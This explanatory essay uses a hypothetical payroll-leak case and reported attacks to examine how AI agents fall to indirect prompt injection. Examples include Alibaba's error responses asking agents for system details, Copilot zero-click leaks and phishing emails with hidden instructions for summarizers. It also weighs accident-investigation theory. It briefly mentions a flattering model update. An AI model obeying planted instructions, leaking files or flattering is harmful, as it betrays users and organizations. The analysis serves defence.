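# Manipulated AI agents: agent error or system failure?

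## How an AI agent is manipulated, and what an investigator must explain

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as email or a browser, that it uses to act for a user. The model reads whatever those tools return, so anyone who can put text where the tools will retrieve it can try to steer the model. Security researchers call the planted text "injected content" and the manipulation "prompt injection". When a manipulated agent causes harm, an investigator can trace the harm to the agent's own mistake or to the conditions that made the mistake likely and let it cause harm. Accident researchers call the first the person approach and the second the systems approach.

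In a hypothetical case, a company runs an AI office assistant that can read each employee's mail, search the shared drive and send messages. A payroll manager asks it to summarize her inbox, which holds about thirty emails. One is from a stranger and includes a passage addressed to AI assistants, asking them to send the current salary file to an outside address. The assistant finds the file and sends it, then gives the manager a good summary of her mail. She never opens the stranger's email, and learns of the leak a week later from a colleague whose salary has appeared online.

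### Agent, tool and context

The model at the center of the assistant takes in text and produces more text. Its context is everything it has in front of it at a given moment. A tool is a program that the model can set going by writing a request in an agreed form. Around the model sits ordinary code, which Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, call scaffolding: it assembles the context, passes requests to the tools and pastes in the results. On the morning of the leak the sequence runs roughly like this:

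1. The scaffolding puts the company's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the manager's request into the context.
2. The model writes a request to the mail tool. The tool fetches the emails, and the scaffolding adds their text to the context.
3. The model continues from there. It writes a request to search the drive, then a request to send a message with an attachment.
4. The scaffolding carries out both requests, because both have the right form and the assistant has permission.
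5. The model writes the summary.

The outsider's email enters at step 2. From then on, the company's instructions, the manager's request and the email form one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. David C's 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into, say, a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by telling the database engine which part of a query is the command and which part is only a value, which the engine will then never run. A language model has no such internal division. It predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them.

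Developers try to separate outside text from instructions by marking it as data and training models to give it less authority. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* lists such training among the company's defenses. These measures make a model less likely to follow a stranger's instructions, but the stranger's text still arrives by the same channel as the user's. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers can eliminate SQL injection. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from.

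A blanket rule against acting on anything in an email would make the assistant much less useful, since people want it to answer a client's question or book the meeting a colleague proposes. How easily an attacker can manipulate the assistant depends partly on the user's wording. OpenAI advises against broad requests, such as telling an agent to review the inbox and take whatever action is needed, because they make it easier for malicious content to mislead the model. The payroll manager's request was narrow, and "summarize" cannot reasonably be read to include sending salaries to a stranger, so the case looks plainly like a mistake by the assistant.

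### Manipulation, error and misuse

The stranger's email is an indirect prompt injection, because the injected text reaches the model through a source the agent reads. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a line telling the recruiter's model to approve the application. In a direct prompt injection, the manipulative text comes from the user, who is typically trying to talk a chatbot out of its rules. OpenAI uses the term "prompt injection" only when the text comes from a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, which excludes the direct kind. An investigator needs the distinction to establish who was wronged, because the user is the attacker in a direct injection but usually one of the victims in an indirect one.

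The salary file could have reached the same outside address without an injection. The assistant might have confused two files with similar names and attached the wrong one to a routine reply. Agents do go wrong without an attacker. Ezell and colleagues mention one that had remote access to its user's computer and made changes that left the machine unusable. Or the manager might have told the assistant to send the file to a competitor, which would be misuse by the user rather than an error by the agent.

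All three leaks look the same in the recipient's mailbox. To tell them apart, the investigator has to know what was in the model's context when it wrote the request to send the email. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers and deployers to keep full logs of each component's inputs and outputs, including tool responses, and to give them to investigators on request. Public incident databases seldom contain this kind of information.

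### The confused deputy

Computer security named this kind of failure decades before language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which translated code into a form the machine could run, let users name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its home directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

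Hardy asks "Who is to blame?" and considers possible repairs to the compiler. It cannot refuse to write outside the user's own directory, because users have good reasons to write elsewhere. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory holds other sensitive files, and someone would have to amend the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct until the engineers widened the compiler's permissions. Hardy says the compiler "serves two masters", carries some authority from each, and has no way to keep the two apart. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a particular file and authorizes the program to use it. Users who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and they could not give it one they did not have.

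The office assistant is a deputy in this sense. The company and the manager legitimately gave it the power to open the salary file and send mail. The stranger had neither power but used both through the assistant by writing an email. David C adopts Hardy's term but warns that, while designers can fix a classical confused deputy, they can only reduce the risk and limit the damage with a language model because it is "inherently confusable".

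The parallel is imperfect, though. It is easy to say that Hardy's compiler made no mistake, because it did exactly what it was designed to do with a file name that a user had entered where file names belong. It is much harder to say this of the model, because nobody designed the assistant to take orders from strangers' emails.

### The parties

The attacker wrote the email. The user, here the payroll manager, asked for a summary, and the model generated the request that sent the file. The deployer is the organization that builds or runs the product, in this case the company itself, which chose the assistant's tools, set its permissions and wrote its system prompt. The developer is the outside firm that trained the model.

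The developer, the deployer and the user can each change different things. The developer normally controls the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The deployer decides whether an assistant that reads mail can also send it. The user words the request and may also be able to approve an action by pressing a button. One organization can hold two of these roles, as Google does by training Gemini and running it in its Workspace office software.

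The attacker can be a legitimate company. In December 2026 Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud provider, acknowledged that its official command-line tool had returned error responses telling customers' AI agents to hand over details of the user's computer and the agents' own operating instructions. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the company called the responses a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop sending them. The customer who discovered them supplied none of the data, and there is no sign that any agent did.

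### Incidents, hazards and demonstrations

Most people would hesitate to call the Alibaba episode an accident, and the standard definitions support that hesitation. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, an OECD paper (Perset and Aranda, 2024), separates events by whether harm occurred. An AI incident is one in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and certain legal protections, or property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event, including a near miss, that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident".

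The salary leak is an incident because it violates the employees' privacy. Perset and Aranda also count an organization's financial and reputational losses as harm to property. If a mail filter had stopped the outgoing message, the same behavior by the same model would have been a hazard. On the evidence so far, the Alibaba responses are also hazards.

Most demonstrations by security researchers do too. In December 2026 the research team Cato AI Labs described three attacks, named ReLeak, in which an unopened email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant much like the invented one, leak private work data once the user made an ordinary request. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft had closed all three routes by mid-November and that Cato knew of no real attack using them. Such demonstrations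 are frequent; Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four by separate teams in about ten days of July. People in the field do not always keep to the OECD's terms. Ezell and colleagues adopt them but still label EchoLeak an incident. EchoLeak was an earlier Copilot flaw that researchers reported and Microsoft then fixed.

### How common the attacks are

A demonstration proves that an attack route exists, but there is little data on how often attackers use it. In the broadest survey, Google's threat analysts searched for known phrasings of injected instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots that each cover two to three billion web pages. They used Gemini to assess whether each passage was out of place on its page, then checked the results by hand.

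Much of what they found was harmless or self-serving, such as pranks that change an assistant's tone, notes from site owners on how to summarize a page, attempts to promote one business over its rivals, and text meant to keep AI agents away. A small number of passages were meant to steal data, and others to delete a visitor's files. Most of these were written by individuals who seemed to be experimenting. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

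The 32% increase is hard to interpret because Google gives no count, and 32% growth from a very small base is still very small. The search measured attempts rather than successes, and it would also miss unusual phrasings. The archive leaves out most social media. Most importantly, it contains web pages but no private email, so an attack like the one on the payroll manager would never appear in it.

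The evidence on email attacks comes from security companies, which sell protection against the attacks they report. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, describes findings from one of them, Barracuda. The company analyzed real phishing messages that contained a conventional lure for the human recipient and hidden instructions for the assistant that summarizes the inbox. If the assistant complied, its summary would present the message as legitimate or urgent. In another example, the attacker used an invoice email to try to make the assistant add a false task to its summary, a change to a supplier's payment details, so that an employee would wire money to the attacker. In that case, a person misinformed by the agent takes the final action. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

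*Notes from Underground*, by the security company Proofpoint, reports that sellers on closed forums are developing and advertising tools for indirect prompt injection, so criminals evidently expect to profit from the method. Attempts against agents in ordinary use are therefore real and probably increasing, but neither Google's figures nor Barracuda's show how often they succeed.

### Two verdicts on the payroll case

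Most people would first conclude that the agent should have known better, and that view has some merit. The manager asked for a summary, and a competent human assistant would not have sent the salary list to a stranger. A company that accepted this view would focus on the model. It would send the email to the developer and ask for retraining, which means changing the model's weights so that it resists manipulation better, or it would switch to a model with a better record. A cheaper option would be to add a paragraph to the system prompt about requests that arrive by email. The assistant would keep all its tools and permissions, and the company would consider the repair successful if similar emails stopped working.

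If the explanation is that the system should not have allowed it, the company would examine its own settings. It would ask why an assistant that only needed to read mail could also send it, and why nobody had to approve an attachment to an unknown address. The company might remove the sending tool whenever the assistant is reading outsiders' messages. This would follow a rule that David C relays from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that while a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's. Or the company might require the manager's confirmation before any file leaves. Either fix succeeds if the salary file stays where it is even when the next email completely fools the model.

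Both repairs have drawbacks. Retraining can leave the assistant as useful as it was, but the company then relies on the model to judge the next email correctly, and that email will be worded differently. Removing the sending tool works however the email is worded, but the manager can no longer have the assistant read a client's question and send the answer in one step.

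## Two ways to explain an accident

Hospitals, airlines and air forces faced the choice between correcting the operator and correcting the system long before AI agents existed. Much of the vocabulary comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. In the *British Medical Journal* article *Human error*, Reason (2000) criticized how most hospitals handled mistakes and set out an alternative that investigators in many fields have since adopted.

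### The person approach

Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug. Within hours, the ward manager learns that two small bottles stood side by side on a shelf, and that the nurse broke the hospital's rules by picking up the wrong one without reading the label. The nurse admits it. The manager records the cause as a failure to follow procedure, sends the nurse on a refresher course and emails a reminder to the rest of the ward.

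This manager has taken the person approach. People who take it attribute an unsafe act to the forgetfulness, inattention, carelessness or something worse of whoever committed it. They assume that staff are free to work safely or unsafely, so someone who works unsafely is responsible for the result. To prevent a repetition, they try to change that person's behavior and warn the rest. Reason lists the usual remedies: poster campaigns that play on fear, new or longer procedures, retraining, discipline, the threat of litigation, and public shaming.

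The approach has attractions. The manager had identified a cause by the end of the shift, the remedy took a few hours of one nurse's time, and the hospital could tell the patient's family who was responsible. A wider inquiry might take months and end with a request for money. Reason adds that people find it more emotionally satisfying to blame a person than an institution, that managers have an interest in keeping a mistake separate from their own decisions, and that the approach is legally more convenient, at least in Britain. These last three points explain why the approach is popular, but they aren't reasons to think it is correct.

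Selection and training do change how well people perform, though. *Psychological Research on Equipment Design* (Fitts, 1947) collects experiments by psychologists working for the US Army Air Forces. In one of them, 20 pilots and 13 non-pilots tried to reproduce a set pressure on a control stick, and the pilots were consistently more accurate. The experiment could not separate the effects of training and selection, and pilots with more than 1,000 flying hours did no better than those with fewer than 800.

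Reason objects that the person approach isolates an act from its surroundings and so hides two facts: the best people often make the worst mistakes, and mistakes recur because the same circumstances can provoke similar errors in different people. If the two bottles stay side by side, sooner or later another nurse will pick up the wrong one.

### "Pilot error" in the cockpit

The classic evidence that the same errors recur in the same circumstances comes from military aviation. According to *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (Roscoe, 1997), the term "pilot error" appeared increasingly often in American accident reports during the Second World War. In 1943 Lieutenant Alphonse Chapanis, the only psychologist at Wright Field in Ohio, had to work out why pilots and copilots of the P-47, B-17 and B-25 so often retracted the wheels after landing when they meant to retract the flaps, the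 movable wing panels that give extra lift at low speed.

Chapanis noticed at once that the two controls sat side by side and were in most cases identical switches or nearly identical levers. Copilots of the C-47, a transport aircraft whose controls were separated and worked differently, never made the mistake. As a quick wartime fix, Chapanis put a small rubber-tired wheel on the end of the wheel control and a wedge on the end of the flap control. The mistake stopped in the modified aircraft.

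Roscoe wrote this history half a century later, largely from memory and correspondence, and gives no counts of accidents before and after. The C-47 comparison is also loose, since flying a transport differs in many ways from flying a fighter or a bomber. The repair is better evidence, because the same crews kept flying the same aircraft and only the knobs had changed.

After the war Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, working at the same base, looked for the pattern in 460 errors in operating aircraft controls, which they collected through interviews and written reports. In a passage quoted by Walsh (2022) in *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer*, they wrote that engineers were customarily responsible for accidents due to faulty equipment, while "those in charge of selection, training, and operations" were responsible for accidents due to pilots' errors. Fitts and Jones started instead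 from the premise that a great many accidents result directly from how engineers design cockpit equipment and where they put it. Practically all the pilots, whatever their experience or skill, said they sometimes made errors with the controls.

According to a newspaper story about a postwar air force study on the same subject, half of the errors consisted of operating the wrong control, such as the flaps instead of the landing gear. Nearly a fifth were faulty adjustments, and in nearly another fifth the pilot had forgotten something. The story's headline was *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*.

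In a companion report, *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display*, Fitts and Jones (1947) analyzed 270 errors in reading and interpreting instruments. Thirty-six were misreadings of the altimeter by 1,000 feet. Pilots of every group and level of experience made errors in reading instruments, and Fitts and Jones concluded that proper design should eliminate most of them, though only after much more research. Their data were anonymous accounts of errors that pilots had made or seen, so the figures don't show how often such errors happened per flight or how many led to a crash. Their conclusion about design was a judgment based on these accounts, and they had not yet tested it.

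An experiment by Joseph Weitz in the volume that Fitts edited comes closer to a test. Weitz built a mock-up with seven control handles, four of them in use. Pairs of colored lights signaled which handle to pull. After eight trials and a short rest, Weitz changed the positions of the controls and ran eight more trials. One group had handles that all looked alike. Their errors jumped after the change and stayed above those of a comparison group whose controls had not moved. Another group had handles that differed in shape and color by function. Their errors rose very slightly at the change, and from then on they did as well as their own comparison group. A few minutes at a mock-up is very different from landing a bomber, but the two groups faced the same change and differed only in their handles.

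In *Lectures on Men and Machines*, the psychologists Chapanis, Garner and colleagues (1947) told naval officers that little could be done to change human beings, a job they would have to leave "to Darwin". They also argued that the services could pick pilots to suit the aircraft while there were few aircraft. Once the services needed many pilots, they could not be as selective, so it made more sense to design the aircraft to suit the pilot.

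The same kinds of error occurred outside aviation. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) applied the same questions to driving and computer use. Control errors in driving and computer use were very similar, but the categories for errors in reading instruments fit less well.

### Active failures and latent conditions

Reason's version of the systems approach starts from the premise that people will make errors even in the best organizations. An error is then a consequence that needs explaining, and the investigator mainly asks how and why the defenses failed.

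An active failure is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the patient or the machine, such as a slip, a lapse, a mistake or a broken rule. Its effect is usually immediate and short-lived. The nurse's active failure was taking the wrong bottle. A latent condition is a weakness that comes from an earlier decision by a designer, builder, manager or procedure writer, and it may cause no harm for years. Perhaps the purchasing department changed suppliers, and two drugs arrived in matching bottles. That decision could have been reasonable if the new supplier was cheaper and reliable.

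Some latent conditions, such as matching bottles, understaffing and fatigue, make errors more likely. Others leave a lasting gap in the defenses, such as an alarm that goes off so often that nobody believes it. Reason compares active failures to mosquitoes and latent conditions to the swamp where they breed. People can swat the mosquitoes one at a time, but more will come until somebody drains the swamp. Active failures are also hard to predict in detail, whereas an organization can find and repair latent conditions before anything happens. In the payroll case from the previous section, the company could not have predicted the wording of the stranger's email, but it could have found out from the settings that the assistant was able to send attachments to outside addresses without approval.

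The Swiss cheese picture shows how the two combine. Each defense is a slice with holes that open, close and move. A hazard reaches the victim only when the holes in many slices line up for a moment. A hospital might have a pharmacist, a barcode scanner and a second nurse check each bottle before it reaches the patient. If each check misses one wrong bottle in ten, and the misses are independent, one wrong bottle in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) gets past all three. If the checks all fail for the same reason, such as a night shift with too few staff, as many as one in ten can get through. Much of the value of looking for latent conditions comes from finding such shared causes.

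*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* points out that the Swiss cheese metaphor draws attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. In the metaphor, the holes line up by chance, but an attacker can keep trying routes until one gets through every defense. Multiplying the failure rates of the separate defenses will therefore make the system look safer against attacks than it is.

Reason sees people as a source of safety as well as error. He describes small adjustments by the people on the spot as one of the most important safeguards in nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, nuclear power stations and air traffic control centers, which have fewer accidents than their hazards would suggest. In an emergency, control passes from the usual hierarchy to whoever has the expertise. These organizations also expect errors, rehearse for them, and look for general reforms after a single failure.

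### STAMP and CAST

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that a model built around failures missed a growing class of accidents. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, she argued that new technology was changing how accidents happen, so investigators needed a new way to explain them. She called her model STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) and gives a full account of it in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011).

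STAMP treats safety as a problem of control. Every hazardous system has safety constraints, which are conditions that must hold if nobody is to get hurt. For example, two aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart. Controllers, which can be people, software, management teams or regulators, enforce these constraints. Each controller acts on whatever is below it, receives feedback, and relies on a process model, its picture of the state of what it controls. An accident happens when the controllers together fail to enforce a constraint, often because one of their process models was wrong.

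In such an accident every part may work as its designers intended. A standard example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. In the most likely explanation, the lander's legs unfolded during the descent, and the jolt briefly triggered the sensors meant to detect the ground. Engineers knew this could happen. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still about 40 meters up. No part had broken, but the software's process model was wrong, and nobody had specified that it should ignore signals from that phase of the flight.

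Leveson's method for investigating accidents with STAMP is CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on System Theory. Her handbook of 2019 divides it into five steps. Applied to the bombers whose crews retracted the wheels on the runway, they would run like this:

1. Assemble the basic information. The investigator defines the system, the hazard and the safety constraint, sets out the events without judging anyone, and lists the questions they raise. MIT OpenCourseWare advises students to state the hazard as a condition of the whole system, not as the behavior of one part. Here it is a landed aircraft whose wheels can fold, and not a copilot who pulls the wrong lever. The constraint is that the wheels must not retract while they carry the aircraft's weight.
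2. Model the safety control structure. This is a diagram of everyone and everything with a part in enforcing the constraint, and of the instructions and feedback that pass between them. It would include the copilot, the pilot, the designers of the cockpit, the training command and the officers who classified accidents.
3. Examine each component. For each one the investigator records its responsibilities, what it did or failed to do, and why that seemed right at the time. The copilot believed that his hand was on the flap lever, and nothing about the feel of the lever suggested otherwise.
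4. Examine the structure as a whole. The investigator looks for faults in communication, safety culture and management, and for changes that eroded safety over time. The custom that Fitts and Jones described is one such fault. If a report marked "pilot error" went to the training staff, the engineers who could have changed the lever had no reason to see it.
5. Recommend changes to the control structure, and check later that they work. Shaped knobs would be one. Another would be an interlock, a device that disables the wheel lever while the aircraft is on the ground. A third would be to send reports of pilot error to the designers as well.

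An investigation that stopped at the copilot would have produced none of these recommendations. *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a lecture from the same MIT OpenCourseWare course, calls the assumption that an accident has one root cause "root cause seduction." The assumption gives people an illusion of control, and organizations that make it tend to fix one symptom after another while the same accident keeps happening.

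### Where the two models disagree

Reason's model and Leveson's lead to much the same repairs for look-alike levers, but they disagree about what causes an accident. In Reason's model, something has to fail or be missing, as when a person makes a slip or a check has a gap. In *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a related method for analyzing hazards in advance, Leveson uses a broader account of causation in which accidents can also arise from unsafe interactions between components that have not failed.

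They also draw causation differently. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*, a 2023 review, classes the Swiss cheese model as "complex linear". Many factors contribute, but the hazard still travels in a line across the picture. Leveson's diagrams are full of loops, because each controller reacts to feedback about what the others have done. The difference affects the advice. After the wrong-bottle error, a reader of Reason might add another slice, such as a second nurse to check the first. A reader of Leveson would worry that each nurse will wrongly assume the other has read the label, in which case the two can let through more errors than one nurse who knows that nobody else is checking.

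Reason's model is simple enough for a ward to use in an afternoon. CAST takes longer and needs access to people well above the ward. The extra effort is most worthwhile when software is involved, because software usually does what its instructions and inputs lead it to do, so an investigator looking for a broken part may find nothing.

The payroll leak shows why Leveson's framing is useful for AI agents. In Reason's terms, sending the file looks like the active failure, so the investigator soon has to decide whether a model can commit one. With CAST, the investigator can make progress without answering that question. The constraint is that salary data must not leave the company unless an authorized person decides to send it. The only thing enforcing that constraint was the model's judgment about an email.

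### Judging what the operator did

Both models require an investigator to ask why an act seemed reasonable to the person who did it, but the investigator knows how things turned out and the person did not. People who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which is called hindsight bias. Suppose a doctor sends home a patient with a headache and a slightly stiff neck, and the patient dies that night of bleeding in the brain. A colleague reading the notes the next day sees the stiff neck as a warning, but the doctor had seen a dozen people that week with headaches and sore necks who all turned out to be fine.

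Knowledge of the outcome also affects judgments of blame. In 1991 Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anesthesiologists to rate the care in 21 cases in which patients had been injured. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. When the injury was permanent instead of temporary, the share of ratings of "appropriate" fell by 31 percentage points. The reviewers were experts, so investigators cannot expect expertise alone to protect them from this bias. In her handbook Leveson advises investigators to watch for "should have" in their own drafts, because it often means that the writer is judging from the outcome.

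The remedy is to reconstruct the situation as it looked to the people involved. In *The Field Guide*, Sidney Dekker (2017), a safety researcher and pilot, calls the belief that human error causes accidents the "old view" and builds his method around reconstructing people's "unfolding mindset". He works from the principle of local rationality, which holds that people would not have acted as they did unless it made sense to them at the time, given what they knew, what they were attending to and what they were trying to achieve.

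Fitts quotes a wartime pilot's account of flying through cloud in close formation. The pilot could see only the neighboring aircraft, did not know where the rest of the group was, and was certain that staying close was much safer than breaking away. The pilot could not look at the instruments for long enough to be sure that the aircraft was not turning or losing height, and began to feel all sorts of false movements. If the aircraft had hit the ground, an investigator might have written that the pilot neglected the instruments, even though looking down for longer would have risked a collision.

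Explaining an act by its local rationality does not mean approving of it. A driver who races to a hospital at twice the speed limit also has reasons. The substitution test helps investigators judge whether the act was unusual. In his 1997 book on organizational accidents, Reason took the test from Neil Johnston, an airline pilot who wrote about human factors. The investigator imagines a different person with the same training and experience in the same situation, and asks whether that person would probably have done the same. In the wrong-bottle case, the hospital could describe the shelf, the shift and the workload to several nurses from similar wards. It should not tell them what happened to the patient, or hindsight bias will distort their answers. If most of them say they might well have taken the wrong bottle, replacing the nurse will achieve little.

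A positive answer has limits too. If everyone on a ward skips the label check, any one of them would pass the test, even though skipping it is dangerous. But the hospital does learn that the problem is bigger than one nurse. The test is harder to apply to a model, because the obvious substitute is another copy with the same weights.

### Objections to the systems approach

A search for causes in the system can go on indefinitely, because every cause has its own causes. An investigator can trace the bottles to the purchasing department, the department's decision to a budget cut, and the cut to an election. The managers who cut the budget had their own local rationality. If the nurse deserves understanding, presumably they do too, and the investigator may seem to have only moved the blame to more senior people. Remote causes also don't explain well why this accident happened and others did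 not, since most hospitals have tight budgets and most of their patients get the right drug. Reason himself asked in a 1999 paper whether investigators were casting the net too widely.

The usual reply is that an investigation should stop where somebody can do something useful. Chapanis stopped at the levers and did not investigate the history of aircraft procurement. The first step of CAST serves the same purpose by fixing a boundary and a constraint before the search for causes begins. Investigators also cannot examine every event in depth. The Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026) advises operators to set clear priorities for which incidents and near misses to investigate. It also reports regulators' complaint that analyses still need to be more rigorous about underlying causes.

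The reply is sensible, but what an investigator considers useful depends on who is paying and what they are willing to change. In 1986 the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, relying heavily on Soviet accounts, put most of the blame for the Chernobyl disaster on the operators. In 1992, with more information, they shifted the emphasis to the reactor's design and withdrew some of the alleged violations. Reason was still using the operators' violations as an example of active failure in 2000. An investigator who stops early can therefore misdescribe even the last act before the accident.

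Critics also complain that layered models are too vague to test. The Swiss cheese model doesn't specify what counts as a slice or how many slices there should be, and a determined investigator will find some holes after any accident. Even people who admire the model can overuse it. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* quotes a safety expert, Ronald Westrum, who once watched six conference speakers in a row show the same diagram.

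This criticism is largely right about the picture, but it does less damage to the claims investigators use the picture to make, because a claim about a particular latent condition can be tested. If look-alike handles cause errors, changing their shape should reduce errors, and in Weitz's experiment it did. A list of latent conditions that nobody has tried to fix is much weaker evidence. An investigation is most useful when the investigators predict what will change if the organization accepts their recommendations. Safety specialists have since ranked kinds of fix by how much each still depends on people being careful.

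The third objection is that "no blame" can become an excuse. Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, two physicians prominent in the patient-safety movement, argued this in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2009. They accepted that most errors are honest slips by committed people and that looking for faults in the system had been the right response. But many doctors and nurses still failed to clean their hands between patients, even in hospitals that had put dispensers everywhere and explained the reasons. They argued that once a hospital has removed the obstacles, trained its staff and started auditing them fairly, someone who keeps ignoring the rule is making a choice. They proposed penalties after a warning, including a temporary loss of the right to treat patients.

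The conditions Wachter and Pronovost attach to penalties matter as much as the penalties themselves. They would have the hospital repair the system first, then hold individuals responsible for the failures that remain. A hospital that punished people for not cleaning their hands when the nearest sink was at the other end of the corridor would be blaming them for a problem with the system.

### Just culture

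Many proponents of the systems approach already accepted that some acts deserve blame. Reason writes that some unsafe acts are egregious but the vast majority are not. He cites a finding from aircraft maintenance that about 90% of quality lapses were judged blameless, though this figure covers only one industry and depends on who did the judging. He argues that an organization needs a just culture, meaning a shared understanding of which acts are blameless and which are blameworthy.

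The most widely used way to draw the line comes from David Marx, an engineer and lawyer whose work on aircraft maintenance Reason cites. Marx distinguishes human error, at-risk behavior and recklessness. Human error is doing something unintended, like picking up the wrong one of two matching bottles. The organization should support the person and repair the conditions that led to the error. At-risk behavior is a habit whose risk the person no longer notices or believes is justified. For example, a nurse may scan a sheet of copied barcodes kept on the drug trolley instead of each patient's wristband, because it is faster and nothing has ever gone wrong. The organization should coach the nurse and find out what makes the shortcut attractive, which is often a slow scanner or an impossible workload. Recklessness is consciously ignoring a serious and unjustifiable risk, as when a surgeon operates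 drunk. Marx would discipline the surgeon even if the patient comes to no harm.

Under this scheme, the severity of the injury should not affect the response, so a slip that kills a patient should be treated the same as a harmless one. Organizations find this very hard to accept. The anesthesiologists' ratings suggest that this is because the same conduct looks worse when the outcome is bad.

A just culture is fairer to staff, and it also helps organizations get the information they need. Reason argues that without reports of mishaps and near misses, nobody can find the conditions that repeatedly lead people into error, and that people report only where they trust the organization. He believes the lack of a reporting culture in the Soviet Union was a crucial factor in Chernobyl. Fitts and Jones had faced the same problem on a small scale when they asked pilots to describe their own mistakes,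 and they took every report anonymously.

Dekker objects that somebody still has to apply the three categories. Usually it is the employer, who may be responsible for the slow scanner and would prefer to find that the nurse was reckless. The employer also has to decide what the nurse intended and whether the nurse saw the risk, and the nurse's own account may be the best evidence of both.

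## What "agent error" means when the agent is a model

When a company's AI agent leaks a file, the company can't question, coach or suspend it in the usual sense, as a hospital could with a nurse. It is therefore less clear what the company means when it says that the agent made an error. It could mean that the model did something other than what its developer or deployer intended (a departure claim), that the model is the part that needed to be different to prevent the harm (a remedy claim), or that the model is to blame (a fault claim).

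### Departure, remedy and fault

With people, all three claims are often true at once. A surgeon who operates drunk and injures a patient has broken the hospital's rules, would probably have done no harm if sober, and deserves blame. But each claim can be true without the others.

Developers have a standard for how a model should treat text that arrives through a tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes this standard as using the text but never obeying it. The payroll assistant clearly departed from it. If someone had posted the salary file on a public web page a week earlier and the attacker already had a copy, the assistant's departure would have been just as bad, but a better model would not have kept the salaries private.

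Suppose a company tells its purchasing agent to accept changes of delivery address from a long-standing supplier, and a thief takes over the supplier's mailbox and redirects a shipment. The agent did what the company meant it to do, but if nothing else in the process could have caught the switch, the remedy was still a more suspicious model. Most real cases have several possible remedies. For example, removing the sending tool would also have prevented the payroll leak. Anyone who says the model should change therefore has to explain why that is better than the alternatives.

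Fault is harder to illustrate with a model, because people dispute whether a model can deserve blame at all. A human clerk can, for example by knowingly sending out misleading letters for a fraudulent lender. The clerk is at fault despite doing the job as the employer intended, and replacing the clerk would not have stopped the letters, because a colleague would have sent them instead. If models can be at fault, the same would be true of a model doing the clerk's job.

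### Is agent error always a design error?

Someone who takes the systems approach seriously might say that agents never really make errors of their own. The argument goes like this:

1. A model is a component that people made.
2. Its behavior results from its makers' choices.
3. When a component does harm because of how its makers made it, the error is an error of design.
4. So every agent error is a design error, and therefore a failure of the system.

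The first premise is hard to dispute, and there is good evidence for the second. In a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between a model's capability and its resistance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a hard science test, but attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that resistance depends more on the model family and how it is trained, which are the developer's choices.

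One objection is that nobody specified the behavior. An investigator can usually trace look-alike levers to a drawing that somebody approved, but there is no document instructing a model to obey strangers. Ezell and colleagues mention an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have caused the flattery in combination.

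Training can even produce the opposite of what a developer wanted. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model trained further to resist prompt injection. They gave it emails claiming that the user had already authorized a reply, when the user had asked only for something like a summary. The ordinary Llama model replied in 54.0% of cases and SecAlign in 88.2%. The extra training apparently caused the behavior, but nobody chose it. The second premise is therefore true if "results from" means "is caused by", and false if it means "is what the makers decided on". The third premise requires something closer to the second meaning, because a design error is normally a decision that a competent designer would have made differently.

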